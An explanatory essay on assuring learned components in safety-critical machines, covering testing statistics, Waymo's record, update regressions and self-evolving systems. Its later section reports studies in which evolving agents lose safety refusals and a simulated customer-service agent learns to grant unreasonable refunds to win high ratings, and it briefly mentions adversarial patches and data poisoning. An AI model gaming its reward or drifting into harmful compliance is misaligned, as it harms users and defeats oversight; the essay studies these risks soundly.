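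Segregating software on the truck does not protect against faults in the programs that produced the detector, because the effects of those faults are already in the model. A manufacturer could try to qualify every release of those programs as development tools, but much of the risk would remain. A framework with no faults will still train a model to reproduce wrong labels, and two fault-free training runs can produce different models.

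The opposite approach is to ignore the chain and assess only the finished detector. A good test can reveal faults wherever they came from, including those with causes that nobody listed. This approach is weakest against hidden triggers, rare situations and faults also present in the test data.

TR 5469 takes an intermediate position. Its annex on IEC 61508-3 says that verified software matters for running the model but not for collecting data. It accepts that developers train with off-the-shelf frameworks such as TensorFlow, and cites the converter TensorRT as certified. However, the recorder that stops during hard braking is data-collection software, and its fault can affect how the model behaves in the aisle. Rane's mobile network also lost 84 points of accuracy when converted with TensorRT using a documented procedure, so each converted model evidently needs to be checked even if the converter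 is certified.

It is more useful to separate steps that have a right answer from steps that do not. A converted model should make the same decisions as the original, a resized image should show the same scene, and an exported label file should contain every box that people drew. For these steps, a small checking program can compare input and output each time, so nobody has to qualify the tool itself. Labelling, training and model search have no such reference, because nobody knows the correct parameters for recognising a person. For those steps, the manufacturer needs independent evidence from running the exact converted file on the truck's own chip, using test images that different people have collected and labelled with different software.

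Either kind of check requires the manufacturer to know what went into the model. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), recommends extending configuration control, where necessary, to data, third-party libraries, open-source code and AI tools. If engineers discover the labelling fault two years after delivery, they can use the configuration records to identify which trucks have a detector trained on the bad export.

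## What would justify trusting an AI component, and how much testing would that take?

Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it with or without good reason. After six months beside a truck without an incident, warehouse staff will probably stop looking up when it approaches. Others may distrust a truck with thoroughly proven brakes because it once stopped for no visible reason. Trustworthiness depends on the evidence. Delseny and colleagues point out that in aviation, rail and car making, trusting a system literally means accepting "to place one's life in the hand of the system". An assessor therefore cannot count anyone's confidence as evidence, including the manufacturer's.

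### Evidence that certifiers lose

For conventional software, assessors rely on understanding how the system works as well as on tests. Engineers can explain why the truck brakes at 4 metres, point to the lines of code responsible and run tests to confirm the explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that the most demanding approvals, such as those for airliners, need near-complete understanding of the system because testing alone is insufficient. Engineers have much less of this understanding when the system uses a learned model.

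Nobody can review the detector's parameters the way they would review a design, and methods for explaining its decisions only partly make up for this. One common kind highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the score. It may show that the detector responded to a worker's vest, but not whether the colour or the shape mattered. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in AI certification and explanation methods for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. They concluded that these methods help developers find biases and failures, but will probably contribute little to certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system. Many practitioners chose SHAP, a popular tool, because it was easy to use, although they doubted its reliability.

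Because the link between requirements and behaviour is weak, an engineer also learns less from each test of an AI component. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that nobody validating software can assume that similar inputs produce similar results. But in ordinary code, an engineer can look for the places where the behaviour changes. If the truck brakes for a dummy at 3 metres and at 4, and the code makes no distinction between those distances, the engineer can conclude that it also brakes at 3.5 metres. The detector has no identifiable part that deals with crouching workers, so a successful test with one is weak evidence that it will detect the next.

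Deliberate manipulation undermines statistical evidence because a failure rate describes how often dangerous inputs occur when nobody is arranging them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe tiny image changes that fool a classifier and small stickers that make it misread a real traffic sign. Someone who printed such a pattern on a jacket could produce the dangerous input at will, and poisoned training data could have the same effect. A million hours of testing without such a jacket would not measure this risk. Methods that guarantee resistance to small changes have so far worked only for relatively simple systems. A detector can also resist small changes and still be inaccurate, for example if it consistently misses a worker.

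### Assure the model or surround it?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between a trustworthiness perspective and a dependability perspective. Engineers who take the first seek assurance for the AI element itself, through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions on its output. Those who take the second rely on the AI element as little as possible and surround it with simpler layers, some of which they can assure by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end.

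Their main reason is that this strategy can give strong assurance for the whole system from weak assumptions about the AI. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an independent shutdown system stops it if necessary. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest evidence, while the other two make shutdowns rare. In a warehouse, the detector could slow the truck early and smoothly for people, and a laser scanner could stop it if anything came too close. If the detector missed somebody, the scanner would stop the truck abruptly. Engineers have long used the same approach for bought-in software of uncertain quality.

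The AI element may itself need assurance because those outer layers have limits. A guard that checks the truck's planned path against the detector's own list of people cannot protect anyone missing from that list. A guard with its own simple sensors avoids this problem, but it reacts late and crudely and covers few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A better model can also detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly. If no conventional sensor can recognise the hazard, some of the safety case has to depend on learned perception.

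The better strategy therefore depends on the machine. Stopping is nearly always safe for a warehouse truck, so its manufacturer can rely mostly on a scanner. A car in fast traffic has no equally simple safe response. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for a safety case that combines both strategies. The manufacturer can use one template to argue that a learned sensor performs well enough, with evidence from its development and from real and simulated trials, and another to argue that a safety monitor will deal with the sensor's failures. Both templates list reasons for doubt that the manufacturer must answer, such as too little test coverage.

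Relying on the learned part at all requires evidence of how often it fails. Reviewing its design provides little of that evidence, so most of it has to come from testing.

### How long must a test run without a failure?

Suppose a truck's braking function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without such a failure is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

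A function with a higher rate would be less likely to get through the test. Engineers who want to rule out rates of λ or more can therefore choose t so that a function with rate λ would pass with only a small probability α:

e^(−λt) = α, and so t = −ln(α)/λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the test must last about 3/λ hours. The 95% is the minimum chance that the test would catch an unacceptable function, not the probability that this particular truck is safe.

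| Rate to rule out, per hour | Upper limit of | Failure-free hours needed | One truck | 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |

These times assume that the trucks run day and night. If they run 5,000 hours a year, the 125 days become about seven months. The staff who stopped looking up after six months had seen one truck operate for perhaps 2,500 hours, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above 1.2 × 10⁻³ per hour, or 1,200 times the SIL 2 limit.

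Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes fairly little extra testing, 4.6/λ hours instead of 3/λ. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for 95% confidence to about 4.7/λ hours. In practice, a failure adds more testing than that, because the engineers will want to correct its cause, and the corrected version starts with no test hours.

Frequent updates have the same effect. If the manufacturer replaces the model every 730 hours, or about once a month, a fleet of 1,000 trucks gathers 730,000 hours on each version. If each update makes the earlier evidence worthless, the best claim for any version is

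λ < 3/730,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This meets SIL 1 but not SIL 2, however many years the fleet has been running. The manufacturer also can't make the claim until the end of the month, when it is about to withdraw that version. Reaching the SIL 2 limit within a month would take about 4,100 trucks.

### What the formula assumes

The failure rate must stay constant, which requires the same software and the same conditions. A 125-day test from May to September, for example, would include no workers in winter coats. The test must also contain each situation as often as it occurs in real use, and failures must be independent of one another. A thousand trucks that keep meeting the same few hundred workers provide less evidence than they would if they met different workers over the same number of hours. An assessor who doubts independence can use the method in Salako (2022), *The Unnecessity of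 Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, to check whether that doubt affects the conclusion.

Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. If the detector misses a worker who steps aside, the truck's log will show an uneventful trip. One solution is to let a laser scanner control the brakes during the test and to record what the detector would have done. This also protects the staff while the detector is unproven.

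The records also need enough detail to distinguish a classifier's false alarms from its missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously. The distinction can be hard to make. If a vehicle brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

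### Testing at the strictest levels

The classic statements of the problem predate modern AI and concern ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that failure rate, the expected time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli then examined two possible ways to avoid such long testing.

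Engineers might correct each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

The alternative is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, and the program runs once a second, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot show that versions fail independently when joint failures are very rare. If joint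 failures occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show none. We also cannot assume that two person-detection models trained by different teams fail independently, since the same people may be hard for both to recognise.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion and showed that the returns from debugging diminish quickly. Between failures 40 and 130 of a command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Large faults appear early, and the rest are rare and slow to find. They also warned that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a correction was to run the program for a long time without the correction causing a failure. Retraining a detector calls for at least as much caution.

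In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but it was then uncertain whether the simulator was realistic and judged the results correctly. They also wrote that how low a failure rate can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. They rejected a common reading of their work, that no software can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

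This correction matters for the truck because Butler and Finelli's objection applies to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and SIL 2 braking needs only a rate below 10⁻⁶. A manufacturer with 1,000 trucks and a frozen model could run the test for SIL 2 but not for SIL 4. Yet *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 gives probabilistic testing its strongest recommendation for validation at SIL 4. According to another part of the standard, demonstrating such reliability by testing is very difficult.

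### What earlier knowledge is worth

The formula leaves out what the assessor knew before the test. Regulators can accept that an airliner meets a limit of about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour without requiring 115,000 years of testing because they also have evidence about how engineers designed and checked it. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with test results. The assessor states how likely each possibility is before the test, then revises those probabilities according to how likely the test result would be if each possibility were true.

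Bloomfield and Rushby give a striking comparison. With no other information, n hours without a failure suggest only about an even chance of another n. But an assessor who was already 95% confident that the system had no faults can expect about another 10n hours. The reasoning allows for the worst case. Let θ be the prior confidence that there are no faults, and suppose that a faulty system fails at rate λ. After n good hours, the probability of m more is

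[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(n+m))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)]

With θ = 0.95 and m = 10n, this is at least 96% for any λ, because a very faulty system would probably have failed already and a slightly faulty one will probably last a while longer. With θ = 0.5, the lower bound drops to about 60%.

This approach, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a few statements of belief from the assessor and calculates the least favourable result consistent with them. It also allows approval in stages. If a product's first year of use will amount to 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and a good first year then supports approval for the next. The first users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised staged approval based on accumulated experience alone, but accepts staged approval where there are good prior reasons for confidence.

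A learned model lacks those prior reasons. Nobody can be 95% confident that a person detector has no faults, because every real detector misses some people. The assessor can make a weaker claim, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, but it brings a smaller benefit and still needs support. That support may come from the layers around the model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages if a vehicle's design gives strong grounds for expecting safety before road testing. A laser scanner assured by conventional means could provide such grounds, so putting protective layers around the model could also reduce the testing needed.

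### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The monthly updates looked so damaging because each one reset the evidence to zero. IEC 61508 is similarly strict. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too harsh. A small change can make software much less reliable, but it rarely does, so experience with the old version should still count as some evidence for the new one.

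To decide how much, the assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Sometimes the design supports a high φ. For example, if engineers add an independent monitor that can only apply the brakes, the new truck should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Removing a known defect also supports a high φ, with some allowance for the chance that the correction introduces a new defect.

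Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculated the most that such evidence can contribute. Their result assumes that φ applies however safe the old version really was. Let p be the failure probability per encounter that the assessor wants to rule out, and ε a stricter target that each version is believed, with some prior confidence, to meet. After an unlimited good record for the old version and n failure-free encounters for the new one, the guaranteed confidence that the new version meets p is

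φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

On the day of release, n is zero and the expression equals φ. The guaranteed confidence in the new version can then be no higher than the confidence that the update did no harm, however many miles the old version has driven.

Later tests can still be considerably shorter. If p is one dangerous failure in a million encounters and ε is one in 10 million, with 80% prior confidence in ε and φ = 0.9, the new version needs about 830,000 failure-free encounters for 95% confidence. Without the old version's record, it would need about 1.7 million with the same prior confidence, or 3 million under the simple testing rule.

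Small differences in the assumptions can greatly change the result. Suppose the assessor believes only that trucks developed by the new method are usually better than those from the old one. In the worst case, an outstanding record for the old truck can then reduce confidence in the new one, because it suggests that this particular old truck was exceptionally good and would be hard to match.

Reusing the old version's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one is also wrong. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this gives optimistic results even when the new software is certainly better. Suppose an old detector was equally likely to be perfect or to fail in one encounter in 10, and its replacement is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in one in 1,000. After 100 encounters without a failure,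 the old detector is almost certainly perfect, because one that failed one time in 10 would very probably have failed by then. The new detector could easily have a fault and still pass the same test. Its expected failure probability after passing is about 180 times the figure calculated from the old starting point.

The available calculations fit retrained models poorly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace about 120 in summer. The vehicle is the same in both seasons, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. No analysis of a retrained detector's design shows that it fails only where the old version did. The 2022 paper also points out that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which is no reason to expect it to be safer.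 For such updates, φ would have to come mainly from how often earlier ones made things worse.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a real-world record for testing these arguments. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

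The evidence on injury crashes over the whole period is strong. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 180, and chance would account for a difference of only about 26 either way. This does not settle whether the improvement is large enough. The human rate is about 5.6 times Waymo's, and Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, as saying that even ten to one would be nowhere near good enough.

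The evidence about deaths is much weaker because they are rare. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a requirement of 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026. But the figure assumes no deaths, because it follows from the rule for failure-free testing. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. The figure also assumes that the software stays the same over the whole distance, whereas Waymo updates its software.

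The latest version accounts for only a small part of the record. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November, or about 11 million miles a month if an average ride is 5 miles long. If a version introduced in the last month of the record had twice the previous rate of injury crashes, the overall improvement would fall only from 82% to about 81%. Waymo might detect the change by examining that month separately. It could not detect a doubled death rate this way, because even 11 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above about 27 per 100 million miles, roughly 25 times the human rate.

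If a record spans many software versions, one option is to model the trend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied reliability growth models to how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's road tests, while the software was being updated. Such models can describe steady improvement, but they usually assume that corrections work, so they give little warning of a bad update.

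The long record may be more useful as evidence about the company's updates. If Waymo had released, say, 60 versions and none had been worse than the one before, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its updates make the software worse. This would justify a φ of about 0.95 for the next update, provided that each version had driven far enough to reveal any deterioration and that the next update resembled the earlier ones.

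Events in late 2026 show why that resemblance matters. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* on the car news site Carscoops.

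These events do not contradict the 82%. Incidents without injuries would not appear in a count of injury crashes, and a low average can hide a dangerous response to an unusual situation. Because several cars entered the same closure, the cause was probably systematic, and other cars with the same software would likely repeat the mistake. A regulator would so have good reason to act on a handful of incidents despite 270 million mostly uneventful miles. The fix will be a new version of the software, and miles driven on ordinary city streets can provide little evidence of how that version will behave at the next freeway closure.

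## What goes wrong when software keeps changing itself after approval?

When Waymo fixes a fault, its engineers decide what to change and can test the new version before releasing it. Some software changes without anyone deciding what to change. Even a model that stays the same can become unsafe if its surroundings change.

### Four kinds of change

| Situation | What changes | Who can inspect the change |
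|---|---|---|
| A frozen model in a changing world | The warehouse, the camera or the job, while the parameters stay the same | Warehouse staff see the new lighting but may not know that it matters |
| Periodic retraining by the manufacturer | Possibly every parameter, at each release | The manufacturer's engineers and the assessor, before release |
| Learning in operation | The parameters, a little at a time and differently on each truck | Nobody beforehand, unless the truck waits for approval |
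| An agent that rewrites its memory, tools or code | Notes, programs and working steps, often with the model's parameters fixed | Anyone who reads the files, if they do so before the agent reuses them |

An agent's files are in plain language or program code, so they look like the easiest of these to inspect. But a reviewer who reads the note "customers give high ratings after a refund" may not foresee what the agent will do with it.

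Researchers disagree about which changes count as self-evolution. In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) call a system adaptive if it adjusts its behaviour within a given design, and self-evolving only if it alters the system that produces the behaviour, such as its memory or architecture. By that standard, a truck that retrains its detector every night is only adaptive. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes that end with the task, changes that carry over into later work, and changes that alter the procedure that generates or accepts further changes. The last kind is the hardest to assess, because the software could weaken the check on which its approval depended.

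### A frozen model in a changing warehouse

In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, data drift means that the inputs no longer resemble the training data. A change of season or a replacement sensor with slightly different electrical characteristics can cause it. For the truck, winter coats or new lamps might do so.

Concept drift means that the same input now requires a different output. Suppose the warehouse raises the truck's speed from 2 to 2.5 metres per second. The truck now travels 1.25 metres before the brakes grip and another 2.5²/2 = 3.125 metres before it stops, about 4.4 metres in total. If it still begins to brake 4 metres from a worker, as approved, it reaches the worker at √(2.5² − 2 × 1 × 2.75) = 0.87 metres per second. The truck should now brake when the camera shows a worker 4.4 metres away, an image that did not require braking at the old speed.

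Repeating the original tests would reveal neither problem, because the model still gives the approved answers. TR 5469 suggests methods for detecting drift during operation, but notes that these usually lead to updates to the model. Updates bring other risks, and engineers must know when one is safe to install and how to recognise one that has failed.

### Forgetting, feedback and poor measures

Because training reduces the average error, rare cases such as crouching workers influence it only in proportion to their share s of the images:

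∇L = (1 − s) ∇L_common + s ∇L_rare

In the laboratory, the share s of training images that show crouching workers may be only 0.001, but those images still influence the model. If the truck then learns for a month in an aisle where nobody crouches, s is zero. The model uses the same parameters to detect standing and crouching workers, so a change that improves detection of standing workers can undo what it had learned about crouching ones.

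*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system in a changing environment must forget some things to adapt, so preventing all forgetting would not help. A truck that moves to another warehouse should lose its expectations about the old shelves but not its ability to recognise a crouching person. The formula above does not distinguish between these two kinds of forgetting.

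Learning in operation also creates feedback, because the truck's actions affect the data it learns from. Suppose that, to avoid braking too early, the truck shortens its braking distance by 1% after every stop without contact, treating each one as evidence that it could have braked later. After 29 stops, the distance has fallen from 4 metres to 4 × 0.99²⁹ = 2.99 metres, just below the 3 metres the truck needs. The log still contains no accidents, and the truck can detect the limit only by making contact with somebody.

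TR 5469 discusses a related problem called safe exploration. A system that learns by trial and error needs safety rules while it learns, but those rules limit what it can learn about unsafe situations.

A system can also learn to earn rewards in ways that make it less safe. In an example from the same document, a camera system rewarded for detecting people keeps following one person and may miss critical events elsewhere. If the truck's software loses points for every emergency stop, it can improve its score by raising the detection threshold, which prevents necessary stops as well as needless ones. Gong and colleagues add that an automatic evaluator can also deteriorate, because developers who revise it using outputs it has already selected may reinforce its blind spots.

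All of this can happen in steps too small to notice, which gives weight to TR 5469's warning that continuous improvement moves behaviour away from what people verified. Suppose each night's learning changes the decision to brake or not on 0.1% of images. If these changes fell at random, then after a year the truck would disagree with the approved version on

(1 − 0.998³⁶⁵)/2 ≈ 26%

of images. Real changes would cluster on borderline images, so the total would probably be smaller. Engineers who compared each version only with the previous night's would still see a difference of just 0.1% each time.

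### Fewer errors, more missed people

When the manufacturer retrains the software, engineers can test the new version first, but the result can mislead them if they look only at the average. Suppose they run the old and new detectors on the same 10,000 test cases, and errors fall from 500 to 300.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 350 | 150 |

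The update cut the model's errors from 500 to 300 by fixing 350 and introducing 150. Researchers call the 150 new errors, which the old version would have got right, negative flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines the impact of negative flips as their share of the new model's errors, which here is 150/300, or half.

Whether the new truck is safer depends on what kind of errors these are. They might divide as follows.

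| | Needless stops | Missed people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Fixed by the update | −350 | 0 | −350 |
| Introduced by the update | +110 | +40 | +150 |
| New version | 210 | 90 | 300 |

Errors have fallen by 40%, but the truck now fails to detect 80% more people. If all 40 new misses involve crouching workers, the update has created a hazard that does not show up in the average.

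A new error can also be more dangerous than an old one of the same kind. Staff may have learned over months that the truck always stops for someone crouching at a shelf. The manufacturer may have put up mirrors and warning signs where the old version was weak, but not where the new version is weak.

### How often updates break what worked

An update can cause negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model got right, even when it brings no overall improvement. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. Each was right on 78.3% of images, but they differed on 10.4%. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of all images, or 6.6% of those the old model got right.

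Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the same effect in published language models. The table gives some of their results.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Formerly right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Harder mathematics | +7.5 points | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
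| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Harder mathematics | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Short programs | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |

The multiple-choice figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the old model's right answers would have been lucky guesses. The models were also small, came out between late 2023 and April 2025, and answered without an extended reasoning phase. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models and no direct evidence about a truck's detector. The useful finding is that every update introduced errors, including those that raised accuracy by more than 20 points.

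Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting which cases an update will break, including the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved from the old model's, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three trials, the better signal flagged 29% to 40% of the new errors, but overall results clearly improved in only one, because the old model also got some of those requests wrong.

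Engineers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. When they retrained the same design, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images and left the overall error rate almost unchanged. But for the truck, the penalty can directly preserve the old version's behaviour only in situations that appear in the training images. If those images include no crouching workers, the penalty does not directly constrain how the new version responds to them.

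### NASA's adaptive flight controls

In the 2000s, NASA tested flight controls meant to adjust after damage, when an aircraft no longer responds as its designers expected. Its engineers fitted a modified F-15 with a neural network that adapted the controls in flight. They simulated a failure by freezing one of the movable tail surfaces, and pilots flew in formation with and without the adaptation.

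As with the retrained detector, an improvement came with a new problem. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but that pilots experienced a tendency towards roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections feed the movement they are meant to stop.

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, found that civil aviation certification assumes that developers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before operation. The designers of an adaptive controller cannot specify the right response to every kind of damage in advance, because adaptation is meant to handle damage they did not foresee. They also cannot test the final parameters, which do not exist until the aircraft is damaged. They can still verify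 the learning rule and any limits on it, but this supports a different claim from the one certification expects.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

An agent can change a great deal even if its language model stays frozen, because it can rewrite the notes, tools and workflow it relies on. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They tested changes to memory, workflow, tools and the model itself.

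In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without those strategies. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for solving programming exercises. The researchers also tried a simple remedy in each experiment. They told the memory agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and they added a safety instruction to the evolved workflow.

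| Agent and measure | Before | After evolution | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The winning workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at a task and then selected one answer. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful. Nobody had measured safety during the search, so the search did not penalize this tendency.

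Changes to the model itself reduced safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues trained language models for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had generated themselves, and checked their safety every 10 steps. Safety declined steadily, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

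Researchers followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it 10 test questions after every 10 rounds. Its safety remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed, so an assessor who had tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to use refunds to get high ratings.

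In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 misleading histories by hand and showed them to seven leading models. Several models chose the historically successful but harmful action in more than 60% of cases, while none did so without the histories. The test shows that the models are susceptible, but because the researchers designed the histories, it does not measure how often such histories arise in practice.

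A tool that an agent creates can be safe for one job and unsafe for the next. In 25 test cases, agents could create a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. In 34.5% the tool was defective, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues that developers must check safety when a system accepts an update and again when it reuses the result. Errors can also spread between agents. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent could store a false result in shared memory, and another could retrieve it and use it to control a tool.

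Newer studies compare evolving agents with unchanged ones more directly. In *SEABench* (2026), evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), while unchanged agents had 833 in the same number of attempts (24%). The evolving agents also usually completed more tasks. The test procedure searched for conditions that lead to failure, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that severe losses of ability were concentrated in a small number of evolution paths, and that average performance could improve despite them. If 1,000 trucks each learned separately, the fleet could therefore become safer on average while a few trucks became dangerous. The checks made before accepting an update agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Safeguards reduced harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of missed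 improvements rose from 0% to 16.5%.

None of these agents controlled a real machine, and a truck doesn't need to refuse requests for malicious code. But the agents lost a safety property that nobody was measuring while they improved at the measured task, and the same may happen to the truck. For example, it could lose its ability to detect crouching workers.

### Robots that change their own bodies

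In their survey of humanoid robots, Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot as five parts that can change: its control policy, perception, memory, workflow and body. A fast loop controls the robot's movements over milliseconds to seconds, while all five parts stay fixed. A slow loop uses the robot's experience to update those parts over hours to months.

A software agent has no equivalent of a body. The body includes the sensors, motors and dimensions as the software represents them, and it changes as parts wear out or people replace them. Suppose a forklift's camera is 2 metres above the floor and its software estimates a person's distance from the angle down to their feet. If the forklift recalibrates the camera's tilt with an error of 2 degrees, it may begin braking about 3.7 metres from the person instead of 4. That uses up a third of its margin, even though the person detector has not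 changed.

Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures that follow a robot over time instead of scoring a single version:

- how quickly it adapts
- how much it forgets
- what the transition costs while it is learning
- how often an update makes safety worse

They found no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids. They also found that no existing system explicitly guarantees that an update preserves safety-critical abilities, and that most safeguards ignore changes to the robot's body.

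The survey finds that developers increasingly put changes into small, reversible modules and leave the main model alone, which should make a bad update easier to undo. It also finds that checking updates is moving from people to world models, which are learned models that predict the results of a robot's actions. This could repeat the problem of two checks with the same blind spot. If the robot's experience includes no crouching people, a world model trained on that experience may not predict that an update will endanger them.

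According to Feng and colleagues, no system yet achieves the full loop in which software and hardware evolve together. Nobody therefore has an operating record for estimating how often such robots would become unsafe.

### Passing every test and failing just beyond it

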